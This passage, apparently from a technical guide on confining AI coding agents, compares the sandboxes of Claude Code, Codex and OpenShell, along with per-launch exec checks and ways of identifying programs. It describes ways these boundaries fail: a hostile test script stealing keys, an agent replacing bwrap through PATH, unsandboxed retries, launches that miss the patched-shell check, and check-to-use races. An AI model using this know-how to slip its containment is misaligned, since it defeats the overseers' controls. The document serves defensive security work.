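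The last filters also block calls that could weaken the other controls. These include ptrace, which lets one process inspect and control another, and the calls for joining or creating namespaces. The filters also block the setup of io_uring, a queue through which a process can request file and network operations without making a separate system call for each. A system call filter could not check the operations in that queue.

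At step 2, OpenShell refuses to continue if the runtime is running as root or holds any capability. It also requires Landlock version 3, which arrived in Linux 6.2, so that denying writes to a file also prevents truncating it.

The launcher has to be trustworthy as well. OpenAI says that on Linux, Codex uses the first `bwrap` program it finds on PATH. If the agent can write to a directory early in PATH, it may be able to replace the program meant to confine it. Codex's default write limits should prevent this unless someone adds such a directory to the writable ones.

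### Running `make test` inside the boundary

Suppose the agent submits `make test` in Codex on Linux with the default settings, which allow writing in the workspace but block network access. Codex cuts off the network with bubblewrap's option for a separate network namespace, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026).

| Launch | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bash | Starts |
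| 2 | make | Starts and reads the makefile |
| 3 | sh | Starts and changes to the `tests` directory |
| 4 | python3 | Starts, and can write test output in the workspace |
| 5 | git | Starts |
| 6 | git-remote-https | Starts, but cannot reach the server |

All six launches succeed because the boundary restricts access but does not check which program is starting. An operation in the last program fails, probably the lookup of the server's address. Git then reports an error, the test script normally fails, and make passes the failure back to the agent.

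The agent may mistake a blocked connection for an ordinary network fault. Anthropic says a program that tries to connect directly from its Linux sandbox may report errors such as "Network is unreachable" and "Temporary failure in name resolution". On macOS, the error may be "Operation not permitted". When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the runtime adds the name of the denied host to the command's result, which makes the real cause easier to see.

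Suppose someone has changed the test script to do harm. The script can overwrite the source code, because writing there is permitted. It can also read private keys in the home directory, because the default settings allow reading almost anywhere. It cannot send the keys to a server or add a start-up file to the home directory. But it could copy a key into the workspace, where someone might later commit and publish it, so denying access to credentials is worthwhile even when the network is off.

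The user can allow access to just the server with the sample data so that the honest test passes. But if the script fetches into the project's own repository, the fetch would still fail, because git also has to write to `.git`, which Codex keeps read-only. Cloning the data into a separate directory inside the workspace would avoid this.

Another solution is to download the data before the agent starts. Codex's cloud service works this way. According to OpenAI, the setup phase has network access and can use secrets, which the service removes before the agent phase. The agent phase is offline by default. The tests then use the downloaded data, which someone has to refresh from time to time.

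### The Claude Code and Codex sandboxes

Both products use the same basic mechanisms on Linux and macOS but differ on Windows and in their defaults.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Off until someone enables it | On in the default permissions mode |
| Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Windows | None natively; Linux sandbox in WSL2 | Native sandbox; Linux sandbox in WSL2 |
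| Default writing | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace, including temporary directories |
| Default reading | Almost the whole machine | Almost the whole machine |
| Default network | Through a proxy, with no domains allowed at first | None |

Claude Code has an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to reach services outside the process tree.

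Claude Code uses environment variables to direct sandboxed commands' network traffic to a proxy, much like OpenAI's abandoned prototype. But in Claude Code the operating system also blocks all direct connections, so a program that ignores the variables fails to connect, whereas in the prototype it would have reached the internet. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore the variables, so they fail even when the user has allowed the server.

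In the running example, git uses the proxy. When git-remote-https first tries to reach the data server in an ordinary interactive session, Claude Code holds the connection and prompts the user for approval. If the user approves, the test continues inside the sandbox with one more permitted host. A plain "yes" lasts for the session, so other commands can then use that host too.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and their child processes. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. To confine these too, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime.

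Both products protect some files inside the directories that commands can write to, because a confined command could otherwise change the product's settings or plant code that later runs unconfined. Codex protects `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. Claude Code's list is longer and includes its own settings, the hooks and configuration in `.git`, shell start-up files, and the `.vscode` and `.idea` directories used by code editors. OpenAI documents the protection of `.codex` and `.agents` when those directories already exist, so creating empty ones beforehand is a simple precaution.

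On Windows, OpenAI had to build its own sandbox. Wiesen explains that Microsoft's AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's aren't. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would separate the agent from the developer's files and tools, and it isn't available on home editions of Windows. OpenAI also considered giving Codex a low integrity level, a Windows label for less trusted processes. But the workspace would have needed the same label for Codex to write there, which would have let every other low-integrity process write there too.

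The sandbox limits file writes with a write-restricted token, an object that holds a process's identity and makes Windows check each write twice. Both the user running the command and an identity on a special list in the token must have permission. OpenAI created one such identity for the sandbox and gave it write access only to the workspace and other configured directories.

Restricting network access was harder. A firewall rule for `codex.exe` would not cover git or python3, and a rule for the developer's account would block the developer's other programs. Windows also cannot apply a firewall rule to the sandbox identity in the token. OpenAI therefore runs sandboxed commands as separate Windows users and blocks outbound traffic from one of them. Vaughan explains that commands that need the network run as another user, which the firewall rules do not cover. Setting up these users and rules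 requires administrator rights. Codex also runs the commands on a private desktop, so they cannot send keystrokes to the developer's applications or read the clipboard.

### What has to fail for the boundary to fail

On Linux, every sandboxed process in Claude Code and Codex still makes its system calls to the same kernel as the developer's other programs. The induction depends on this kernel enforcing the limits correctly. Two other designs put more isolation between the untrusted code and the host's kernel.

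| Boundary | What handles the command's system calls | What an attacker must break |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-kernel sandbox | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, through any call the filters allow |
| User-space kernel | A separate program that does a kernel's work | That program, then the restrictions around it on the host |
| MicroVM | A kernel inside a small virtual machine | The virtual machine software or the hardware isolation beneath it |

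The best-known user-space kernel is gVisor, from Google. It handles most of a program's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host, so an attacker can exploit a bug in the host's kernel only if they can trigger it through that smaller set. Programs that make many system calls or work with many small files may run more slowly under gVisor, and builds and tests often do both.

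A microVM has its own kernel and a few simple virtual devices. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls the guest but not the host. NVIDIA says that in OpenShell's virtual machines, the guest has no network device and communicates with the host through a special socket. An attacker who controls the guest kernel therefore still has no network card to use. The drawbacks are extra memory use, slower starts and the need to copy or share the developer's files and tools.

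Stronger isolation does not make up for a careless policy. If the microVM holds a production password and can reach any server, the test script can send the password out without escaping the microVM. Sharing the developer's entire home directory with the guest would also undo much of the benefit.

A shared-kernel sandbox is a reasonable choice when an agent works on a trusted project with a person present. Unattended work on unfamiliar code needs stronger isolation. Anthropic considers its Bash sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended runs and suggests placing it inside a container or virtual machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated environments such as virtual machines, with a separate one for each user or workload that must not share data. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so a virtual machine is the better outer boundary if kernel bugs are a concern.

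### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, published guidance for coding agents in January 2026. The team argues for enforcing limits in the operating system because the application has no control over subprocesses. Attackers often exploit this by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

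- Block network access except to known destinations, to prevent data theft and remote control of the machine.
- Block writing outside the workspace, where a changed start-up file or a planted program could later run without limits.
- Block all changes to the agent's configuration files and extensions, wherever they are.

Approval cannot override the last control. Hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so only the user should edit the files that define them, and should do so directly.

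NVIDIA recommends six further controls. An organisation should block reading outside the workspace, confine the entire development environment, including hooks and MCP servers, and run the sandbox on a separate kernel. Each action that breaks the isolation rules should need a new approval from the user. The organisation should keep secrets out of the agent's environment and have another component supply them where needed. It should also clear out or replace sandboxes regularly so that code and secrets do not build up in them.

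Codex's defaults nearly meet the mandatory list, as do Claude Code's once the sandbox is on. By default, neither product meets the recommendation on reading files. This matters most when a project needs network access, because a command that can read a private key may then send it out through an allowed connection. In Claude Code, `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` removes sandboxed commands' access to the home directory and other places that hold user files, apart from listed exceptions.

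For organisations, NVIDIA proposes several levels of rules. A company list should block access to the most sensitive files, and neither user settings nor approvals should override it. The agent can read and write freely in the workspace, apart from configuration files. Specific exceptions can allow actions such as reading one SSH key, and everything else needs case-by-case approval. This allows unusual work while preventing a tired user from approving access to the most sensitive files.

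### Settings that undo the argument

The proof holds only if the launcher confined the first process. Under several convenient settings, the launcher doesn't, and the command and all its descendants run with the user's ordinary access.

When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may submit it again with a parameter that turns the sandbox off. In the default interactive mode, the user normally sees a prompt first, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. If a user has allowed `make test` and the download fails in the sandbox, Claude may therefore retry the command without a prompt, and the whole process tree then runs unconfined. The result is the same as with an allow rule in Codex, although the first attempt ran inside the sandbox.

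The `excludedCommands` setting runs matching commands outside the sandbox from the start. Anthropic intends it for trusted tools that cannot work inside the sandbox. Matching depends on the submitted command text, so excluding `docker compose *` does not affect a make target that calls docker. Excluding `make *` would be a serious mistake because the agent can edit the makefile and then run it with full access. If a tool only needs another directory or server, allowing access to it in the sandbox's permissions is safer than excluding the tool.

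Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed by default if the sandbox cannot start because a dependency is missing or the platform is unsupported. A developer who moves to a new machine could lose the boundary this way. The following settings enable the sandbox, require it at start-up and disable retries outside it:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
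  }
}
```

An administrator can deliver these as managed settings, which developers cannot override. On native Windows, Claude Code will then exit at start-up. In version 2.1.285 and later, disabling retries in managed settings also makes Claude Code ignore repository settings that loosen the sandbox, including `excludedCommands`. A developer's personal exclusions still apply, and no managed setting can prevent this. An organisation that cannot accept this needs to run Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

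Codex and OpenShell have comparable choices:

| Product | What weakens the boundary | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Someone approves a request to leave the sandbox | `--ask-for-approval never` |
| Codex | An allow rule runs a command outside the sandbox | Remove the rule |
| Codex | `danger-full-access` turns the sandbox off | `--sandbox workspace-write` |
| Codex | Network access is on without the filtering proxy | `features.network_proxy.enabled=true` |
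| Codex on Windows | The unelevated mode has weaker network limits | `sandbox = "elevated"` under `[windows]` |
| OpenShell | It skips file rules that it cannot apply | `compatibility: hard_requirement` |

In Codex, the `never` approval policy means that the agent does not ask for approval, and the sandbox mode still applies. The agent has to work within the sandbox's limits or report that it cannot finish. This suits automated jobs, but the files and servers they need have to be available from the start.

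Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a container that blocks the kernel features it needs. In that case, OpenAI recommends running Codex with `danger-full-access` and using the container as the boundary instead. The company warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and limits this advice to trusted repositories.

Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for use inside containers, called `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`. It reuses the container's view of running processes, which exposes information that the normal sandbox would hide. This mode is reasonable only when the outer container already provides isolation.

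### One set of permissions for the whole tree

Confinement's main strength is that all descendants have the same limits. This is also its main drawback, because the limits have to allow whatever any one of the programs needs. If the six programs in `make test` need permission sets N₁ to N₆, the boundary has to give each program the union N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ N₆.

In the example, only git-remote-https needs the data server, but allowing that server also lets python3, the test script and every library the tests load connect to it. If the server accepts uploads, any of them could send the source code there. The risk is greater when the allowed destination is a large public site. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create a way to steal data.

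A sandbox's permissions also tend to grow. A package manager needs its registry, a deployment tool needs cloud credentials, and each request is reasonable by itself. After a few months, the sandbox may allow a compromised library to read valuable data and send it out of the sandbox. Separate sandboxes for separate tasks limit this growth, for example by keeping deployment credentials out of the sandbox that runs tests.

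Adding restrictions further down the tree helps only in some cases. With Landlock, a descendant can give up access but cannot gain any. In `make test`, the program that needs the network is at the end of the chain, so each process above it must still have network access when it starts the next one. OpenShell instead ties network destinations to particular programs, which requires reliable evidence of which program is running.

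## Checking each program launch inside the tree

The sandbox in the previous section let all six programs in `make test` start because it limits what programs can reach and doesn't examine their launches. A per-launch check applies a policy every time a process in the tree tries to start a program. It can catch a `git push` that a test script starts, which a rule on the top-level command cannot. Its coverage depends on where the check takes place, and some designs check little more than the first launch.

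### Sudo and programs that start a shell

Sudo is a Unix program that lets a user run commands as another user, usually root. An administrator lists the permitted commands in a policy file called sudoers. If that file permits a text editor that can open a shell, the user can get a root shell that the administrator never meant to allow. Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, the manual for sudoers, calls this a shell escape. Editors, mail programs and pagers (programs that display text one screen at a time) commonly offer one.

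An administrator could permit only programs without shell escapes, but according to the manual, this is often unworkable because so many programs have them. Sudo therefore has two options that act on later launches.

The first, noexec, stops a permitted program from starting any other program. On Linux, sudo does this with a seccomp filter, which every child process inherits. In one of the manual's examples, a user may run the pager `more` and the editor `vi`, but neither can open a shell. The option doesn't work for a build, because make would start but fail to launch sh.

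The second option, intercept, arrived in version 1.9.8. Sudo (2021) presented it as a step beyond logging, which could already show that someone had started a shell from a text editor. With intercept on, sudo checks each new command against the sudoers rules, allows or refuses it, and records the result. An administrator can therefore let someone use a root shell and still control which programs that person runs from it. Sudo can also ask for the user's password again before later launches if the last login is out of date.

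Intercept originally worked by library preloading. Most programs start others through functions in the standard C library, and an environment variable can make a program load replacement versions of those functions. Sudo's replacements contact sudo for a decision before launching anything. This works on many operating systems, but not for statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of the library functions and so don't use the replacements.

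In version 1.9.11, Sudo (2022) added a second method for Linux, based on ptrace, the system call that debuggers use to stop and inspect another process. A seccomp filter picks out the exec calls, and sudo examines each one while the process waits. Because the check happens at the system call, it also covers statically linked programs. Sudo now uses this method by default where it can.

According to the manual, intercept cannot check commands built into a shell, because they launch nothing, and cannot stop a permitted shell from reading or overwriting sensitive files. The Linux method covers the usual exec call but not the related execveat, which noexec does block. The manual calls rules that permit everything except a few named programs "advisory at best", since the same program can exist under another name.

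### How Codex's patched shell works

Codex has an experimental feature that applies policy when a shell starts a program, as well as when the agent submits a command. For this, OpenAI modified two shells, bash and zsh. The protocol in OpenAI's *codex-shell-escalation* works as follows:

1. Codex starts the patched shell inside the sandbox. It sets an environment variable that names a small wrapper program, and it gives the shell an open socket connected to a server outside the sandbox.
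2. When the shell is about to launch a program, it launches the wrapper instead and passes it the program's path and arguments.
3. The wrapper sends these details to the server.
4. The server replies Run, Escalate or Deny, and the wrapper carries out the reply.

In an earlier version, which OpenAI distributed as a separate package, each decision in the user's rules file led to one of these replies. OpenAI documented the mapping:

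| Matching rule | Reply | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | Run | The wrapper replaces itself with the program, inside the sandbox |
| `allow` | Escalate | The server runs the program outside the sandbox |
| `prompt` | Escalate, if the user approves | The server runs the program outside the sandbox |
| `forbidden` | Deny | The wrapper prints an error and exits with code 1 |

"Escalate" means that the program runs without the sandbox but with the user's ordinary permissions, not as root. The wrapper sends its open file descriptors to the server so that the program's input and output still go to the right places. When the program finishes, the server passes back its exit code.

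This design avoids much of the difficulty of parsing shell text. For example, the redirection in `gh pr view 7888 > pr.txt` prevents an ordinary Codex rule for `gh pr view` from matching. The patched shell handles the redirection, then launches gh with the arguments `pr`, `view` and `7888`. The server receives the same arguments gh would, after the shell has processed all quoting and expanded all variables.

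The server also receives the program's path. By this point the shell has resolved any alias and searched PATH, so the received path identifies the file that a bare name such as `ls` refers to, but it does not prove what that file contains.

One submitted command can now lead to several decisions. OpenAI's *feat(core): zsh exec bridge*, the February 2026 change that built the zsh version into Codex, includes a test client that submits one command joining two harmless programs with `&&`. The test requires at least two approval requests for that command, and a tester can accept the first and abort the second.

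### Which launches the patched shell covers

An earlier readme, OpenAI's *codex-exec-server*, says that every exec call "made within that shell" will be intercepted. The limit to that shell is important because the interception is built into the shell itself. The bash patch (Rose 2026, *bash-exec-wrapper.patch*) adds 13 lines to the function bash uses to launch programs, and the zsh patch (Rose 2026, *zsh-exec-wrapper.patch*) changes the equivalent function in zsh. Neither patch changes the kernel or the C library.

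Exec replaces the whole program, so the patch is gone once the patched shell's process becomes make. When make later starts sh, it calls the kernel without going through the patch.

For `make test`, with the patched zsh in place of bash, the coverage is:

| Launch | Program | What starts it | Does the patched shell check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zsh | The Codex runtime | No |
| 2 | make | The patched zsh | Yes |
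| 3 | sh | make | No |
| 4 | python3 | An ordinary sh | No |
| 5 | git | python3 | No |
| 6 | git-remote-https | git | No |

The patched shell therefore checks the same launch that a command rule checks, but with better evidence. If the test script runs `git push`, python3 makes that launch and the server never receives a request, so a rule that forbids `git push` would have no effect.

Coverage can resume further down the tree if another patched shell starts there. In *runtime: prepend zsh fork bin dir to PATH*, Codex developer bolinfest (2026) describes a case in which the shell starts python3, which then starts a zsh script. If the script looks up its interpreter through PATH and finds the patched zsh, the wrapper intercepts the script's commands too. This requires python3 to pass on both the environment variable and the open socket. Codex now puts the patched shell's directory first in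 PATH to make this interception more reliable. A makefile could similarly name the patched zsh as its shell. That should bring the launch of python3 under the check, but the later launches would still escape it.

These conditions are acceptable for a feature that grants extra access. Codex starts the tree with few permissions and adds more for selected launches, so a launch the wrapper misses normally stays in the original sandbox. If that program needs access outside the sandbox, bolinfest explains, it may fail without Codex receiving an approval request. A missed launch is more serious with sudo, which starts the tree as root and tries to block some launches, because the new program already runs as root.

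The outcome is no longer safe if Codex escalates the wrong program. An `allow` rule for make has the same effect here as it does on a top-level command. Make runs outside the sandbox, and launches 3 to 6 also run there without any further check.

### Keeping the sandbox around the patched shell

Adding a second way to run commands can weaken the sandbox, as happened in Codex during the feature's first months. Codex normally builds a request that contains the command and the wrapper that applies the sandbox. The new zsh path took the script out of that request and built a new command from it without the wrapper. In some cases, this gave commands more access to files than the user's settings allowed.

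The repair, *fix: enforce sandbox envelope for zsh fork execution* (Bolin, 2026, pull request 12800), made the zsh path run the original sandboxed request and keep its working directory. It also changed how Codex finds the script inside a request, because the old code recognised a shell only in one position and could miss it behind a wrapper.

Two tests showed the effect of the repair. On macOS, the default sandbox should prevent an agent from running `/bin/ps`, which is a setuid program. Before the repair, Codex ran it on the zsh path and returned its output. After the repair, the command failed. The second test, which is automated, tries to write a file in `/tmp`. Codex ordinarily lets commands write there, so the test first removes the temporary directories from the permitted list. Otherwise, the write would succeed even if the sandbox were working.

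A team that builds its own per-launch check should test it the same way, with an action that only the sandbox forbids. A test that only checks that the policy server received a request would have passed despite this fault.

The server also needs care because it can start programs outside the sandbox. Bolin explains in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code, that the socket must not reach unrelated subprocesses. He adds that when a session ends, Codex must stop any approval in progress and any escalated program it has already started. Killing the sandboxed shell and its descendants might not stop such a program, because the server started it.

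### The state of the Codex feature

The feature has changed form several times. The separate package with patched bash is out of date. According to the history in *Agent IDE*, in February 2026 OpenAI deleted the server that package relied on and moved the wrapper into Codex's own code. By late May, Codex packages included the patched zsh for Linux and for Macs with Apple processors, so users no longer had to supply its path.

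On 1 June 2026 OpenAI was still working on the patched zsh. Codex's newer tool for running commands, unified exec, keeps a terminal session open. To use the patched zsh with that tool, a user had to turn on three settings (bolinfest, 2026, *refactor: hide shell override for zsh fork unified exec*). One of them, `unified_exec_zsh_fork`, was new and marked as under development. OpenAI kept the three separate so that turning on the combination could not silently activate the patched zsh where an organisation had left it off.

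In the combined mode, Codex rejects the model's requests to use a different shell on the local machine, because another shell would not contain the patch. It does not intercept commands that run in a remote environment. An organisation that runs commands both locally and remotely therefore cannot assume that one policy covers them equally.

### Other places to put the check

A patch to one shell covers launches by that shell. To cover launches by make, python3 and git, the check has to be somewhere that all of them pass through. The main options are:

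| Place | Launches it can miss | Main cost | Can arguments change after the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched shell | Any that another program makes | An extra program and a message for each launch | Not by the shell, since the wrapper has its own copy |
| Library preloading | Those by programs that do not use the replaced functions | A message for each launch | Yes |
| Process tracing | Those through a call the tracer does not handle | A pause at each launch, and debuggers stop working | Yes, unless the tracer checks again afterwards |
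| Seccomp notification | Those under an overriding filter | A pause while another process decides | Yes |
| Kernel security hook | Few, if the hook covers every form of exec | Administrator rights and kernel support | No, if the hook uses the kernel's own copy |

Library preloading is the easiest method to deploy, and it works for programs that use the standard library and don't try to evade the check. But the check runs inside the process it is supposed to control, so a program can bypass the replacement functions, either deliberately or because of how it was compiled. Preloading is therefore suitable for logging and catching mistakes, but not for containing hostile code.

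With process tracing, a separate process decides whether to allow each launch. Sudo's Linux method would cover every launch in `make test` if someone ran the command through sudo with intercept on, because all six programs start through an exec system call. But a process can have only one tracer, so debuggers and system call tracers do not work under this method. An agent debugging a compiled program may need those tools.

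Seccomp notification, a newer Linux mechanism, lets a supervisor process check a program launch before it happens. A filter selects certain system calls, and the kernel holds each one and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor can read the caller's memory, which an ordinary seccomp filter cannot do, and find the path of the program that the caller wants to start. It can then refuse the call or tell the kernel to continue. But there is a gap between the check and the launch, so Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy".

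### The gap between check and use

When a program calls exec, it gives the kernel the address in its own memory where the path is stored, not the path itself. A supervisor that checks the path has to read it from that address. If the supervisor approves the launch, the kernel then reads the path from the same address before opening the file. If another thread of the same program changes the path between these two reads, the kernel starts a program that the supervisor did not approve. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

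Tal Garfinkel in 2003 and Robert Watson in 2007 gave the original accounts of this weakness in tools that control programs by intercepting their system calls. The warning in the Linux manual came later. According to Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk, in *seccomp_unotify.2*, Jann Horn of Google reported the problem, and the new text was meant to be strongly worded.

Ordinary seccomp filters avoid the gap because they cannot read a program's memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *seccomp filter*. A filter can therefore safely refuse every exec, as sudo's noexec does, but it cannot allow git while refusing ssh.

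With seccomp notification, a signal can also interrupt the held call, after which the caller's memory may contain something unrelated. The caller can also die, and the kernel can reuse its process ID for another process. Each time the supervisor reads the caller's memory, it has to check with the kernel that the request is still valid before using the result. A process that can install more filters may also add one that takes precedence over the notification. The launcher can prevent this by blocking new filters, as OpenShell's last set of filters does.

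The manual does approve of one use, in which a supervisor with more privileges performs an operation itself, from its own copy of the arguments, and returns the result. For example, it can open a file and place the open descriptor in the caller. The caller's system call never continues, so changing the caller's memory has no effect on the operation. This works less well for exec, because the supervisor cannot load a new program into the caller this way. It could start the program as its own child, much as Codex does when it escalates, but the program would then be outside the original process tree.

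Otherwise, the manual advises supervisors to let a call continue only if another control would stop it from doing harm with different arguments. A sandbox often provides that control. If the caller changes an approved path to that of another program, the new program still has the same limits on files and network access. The check is then useful for asking questions and keeping records, while the sandbox enforces the limits.

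Sudo narrows the gap by checking a second time. Since version 1.9.12, its tracing method stops the process after exec succeeds but before the new program runs any instructions. Sudo then compares the program's path, arguments and environment with those it approved, and kills the process if they differ. By this point, exec has replaced the old program's memory, so the old code can no longer change anything. The preloading method has no second check. The comparison fails for programs that change their root directory, because the same file then has a different path, so sudo kills legitimate programs.

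### Checks inside the kernel

A check inside the kernel can avoid the second read. The Linux kernel calls security hooks at fixed points, including one during exec after it has opened the program file. A policy attached to that hook checks the file the kernel is about to run, whichever program requested it, so the calling program can no longer substitute another path.

An administrator can write such a policy with eBPF, which loads small programs into a running kernel after the kernel has checked them for safety. An eBPF program attached to a security hook can refuse a launch if the kernel's configuration supports this. One attached to a tracing point may only report the launch, and if it reads the path from the caller's memory, it has the same gap as a supervisor.

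On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework lets a monitoring program approve or refuse each exec before it takes effect. The monitor runs as a separate process and gets its information from the kernel. It needs Apple's permission to use the framework, and it must respond within a deadline, so it cannot hold a launch indefinitely while a user decides. These requirements make the framework more practical for a company's security software than for a coding agent that a developer installs alone.

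When the kernel can make the decision itself, hooks delay each launch less than tracing does, but installing them requires elevated privileges. A faulty policy in the kernel can disrupt every program on the machine, and an agent that could change the policy would control the check.

### AgentKernel's proposal

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system layer for agents that includes monitoring of whole process trees. The paper argues that many existing safeguards run in the same process as the agent and cannot control a tool's child processes, a limit NVIDIA also points out.

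In this design, each tool call first passes a set of fixed rules, and a language model reviews unclear or high-impact cases. A privileged program outside the agent then determines which files, network addresses and domain name lookups the call may use. It installs this list in the kernel through eBPF before the tool starts. The tool's child processes inherit the same limits, and the monitor pauses any process that violates them. Finally, another component compares a record of what happened with the agent's stated plan.

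Zou and colleagues pay attention to process trees, but the list they describe covers files and network access, so it is closer to a sandbox with a new policy for every tool call than to a decision about each program. This would still improve on a sandbox whose permissions grow over months, because access granted for one call need not remain for the next.

The list is hard to calculate in advance. Before `make test` starts, the monitor needs the address of the server that holds the sample data, and only the test script contains it. If the monitor takes the address from the script, someone who changes the script can change the policy. If it relies on a fixed description of what the shell tool needs, that description has to be broad enough for every build.

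Engineers choosing controls now can learn from the design in *AgentKernel*, but the paper does not yet show that it works. Zou and colleagues claim that no process in a tool's tree can make a system call outside its list, but they report no experiments that test this. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the eBPF programs and that the agent has no other route to files or credentials. They say tests of speed and security under realistic workloads are pending, and they have put off formal proofs. Their comparison with six other systems uses their own ratings, based on public documentation and code. They also acknowledge that eBPF has limited support on macOS and Windows.

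Pausing a process also protects less than refusing an action, because the program may already have sent a private key, for example, by the time the monitor pauses it. An implementation would need hooks that can refuse the forbidden call, with the pause as an additional response.

### Writing a policy for launches

If a team checks every program launched during `make test`, its policy must allow bash, make, sh, python3, git and git-remote-https for a legitimate test to pass. Three of those six can run arbitrary code, so a hostile test script could delete the source files from within python3 without launching another program. Launch checks can't prevent damage done inside an approved program, so the sandbox must stay in place.

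The check is more useful for the few launches that have a distinct meaning. A policy can require the user's approval for `git push` wherever in the tree it starts, or block programs that deploy software or change cloud settings. It can also cover arguments. Git passes the server's address to git-remote-https as an argument, so a check on launch 6 can reveal a changed address that doesn't appear in the text `make test`. But Python could open the same connection without launching git, and only the network limits would stop that.

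A large build can launch a compiler thousands of times, so most launch checks should be automatic. Unknown programs should run inside the sandbox, as Codex's Run reply allows.

Recording launches is useful even if a team blocks none of them. Sudo's `log_subcmds` setting writes an entry for each new command it intercepts, and when sudo also records the session's output, the entry shows where in the recording the launch occurred. If `make test` gave a strange result, an engineer could use this log to see that python3 had started `git push`, which the agent's own record of submitted commands would not show. The log omits any launch that the interception method misses, so a missing entry does not prove that a program never ran.

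## Establishing which program is running

A launch policy that allows git needs a way to recognise git. Codex's patched shell reports the program's path, but someone may put a different program at that path. Executable identity, the evidence for which program a process is running, can also come from a name, an open file, a digest or a signature. These kinds of evidence differ in strength and in how reliable they remain when files move or change.

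### From a name to a signature

The name a process reports is the weakest evidence of which program is running. The caller can put any name in the argument list, and a process can change the short name that the kernel keeps for it. The name can also differ from the executable's in ordinary use. According to Debian's *fapolicyd.rules*, when an interpreter starts a program, the process usually takes the script's name, so python3 may appear in a process list as `run_tests.py`.

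A path is better evidence if only trusted people can write to that location, but it reveals nothing about the file's contents.

The kernel's record is more reliable, because the kernel opens the program file at launch and keeps a reference to it. A file system identifies each file by an inode number, and a name in a directory points to that number. Renaming a file within a file system leaves its inode number unchanged, while a copy gets a new one. On Linux, `/proc/<pid>/exe` leads to the file that a process is running, even if someone has since renamed or deleted it. But the inode number stays the same if someone overwrites the file's contents in place.

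A file's digest depends only on its contents. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one.

A publisher can sign a program's digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A rule can then accept whatever that publisher releases, including future updates. It may also accept unrelated programs from the same publisher and old versions with known faults.

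The table shows whether a rule written for the original program still matches after each change.

| Evidence | Copied to another path | Renamed | Replaced by a different program | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported name | Can match | Can match | Can match | Can match |
| Path | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open file | No | Yes | Only if overwritten in place | Only if overwritten in place |
| Digest | Yes | Yes | No | No |
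| Signature | Yes, if the copy keeps it | Yes | Only if the same publisher signed it | Yes, if the publisher signed the update |

Suppose a developer builds git, installs it at `/home/dev/bin/git` and puts a copy at `/home/dev/tools/git`. Someone later replaces `/home/dev/bin/git` with a different program.

| File at launch | Rule for the path `/home/dev/bin/git` | Rule for the digest of the built git |
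|---|---|---|
| The original in `bin` | Allowed | Allowed |
| The copy in `tools` | Refused | Allowed |
| The different program in `bin` | Allowed | Refused |

The path rule blocks the real git in `tools` and allows the impostor in `bin`. A rule that requires both the path and the digest to match blocks both programs, which is sensible if nobody should run git from `tools`. A signature rule would not help, because no publisher signed the developer's own build.

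The drawback of a digest rule is upkeep. In AppLocker, a Windows tool for controlling which applications run, an administrator has to update a hash rule for every new version of the file, according to Microsoft's *Select the types of rules to create*. Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker* rates publisher rules as easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than path rules.

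### When to take the digest, and what a pin proves

If a supervisor computes a file's digest and then launches the program by its path, someone can replace the file between the two steps, which is the check-to-use gap described earlier. The supervisor should open the file once, compute the digest from the open file and launch the program from it. Even then, someone with write access could change the contents after the supervisor computes the digest. To prevent this, the file has to be read-only for every process in the tree, or the kernel has to verify the contents as it reads them.

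Scripts stay exposed to tampering for longer. Debian warns that some interpreters read a script piece by piece as they run it, so someone with permission to modify the file can add to it after the integrity check. The remedy is restricting who can modify trusted files.

Directories that hold programs need the same protection as the program files. If the agent can write to a directory, it can rename an approved program and put another file in its place, whatever the permissions on the original file. A path rule would then allow the replacement. A digest rule would block it, but the agent could still disrupt legitimate work by removing the program, or restore an old version whose digest is still on the approved list.

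Some tools fill the list themselves by recording a program's digest when they first encounter it and comparing the file with that digest on later launches. The recorded digest is called a first-use digest pin. OpenShell uses these pins when it gives network access to particular programs. A match proves that the contents are the same as at first use, but it doesn't prove that the first file was genuine. If the agent could write to the directory before then, the tool may have pinned the wrong program, in which case it will refuse the right one later.

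A mismatch is also ambiguous, because an update and an attack both change the digest. Automatically accepting every new digest would defeat the purpose of the pin. Taking the expected digest from the supplier or the package database is better, because it then does not depend on what was on the machine when the pin was created.

### fapolicyd

Fapolicyd is a Linux service that limits which programs can run. It uses fanotify, a kernel interface for monitoring file events. Oracle's *About the File Access Policy Daemon* explains that fapolicyd decides whether to allow each file access by checking the file against a trust database and a set of rules. By default, it trusts files that the system's RPM packages installed and any that the administrator has listed.

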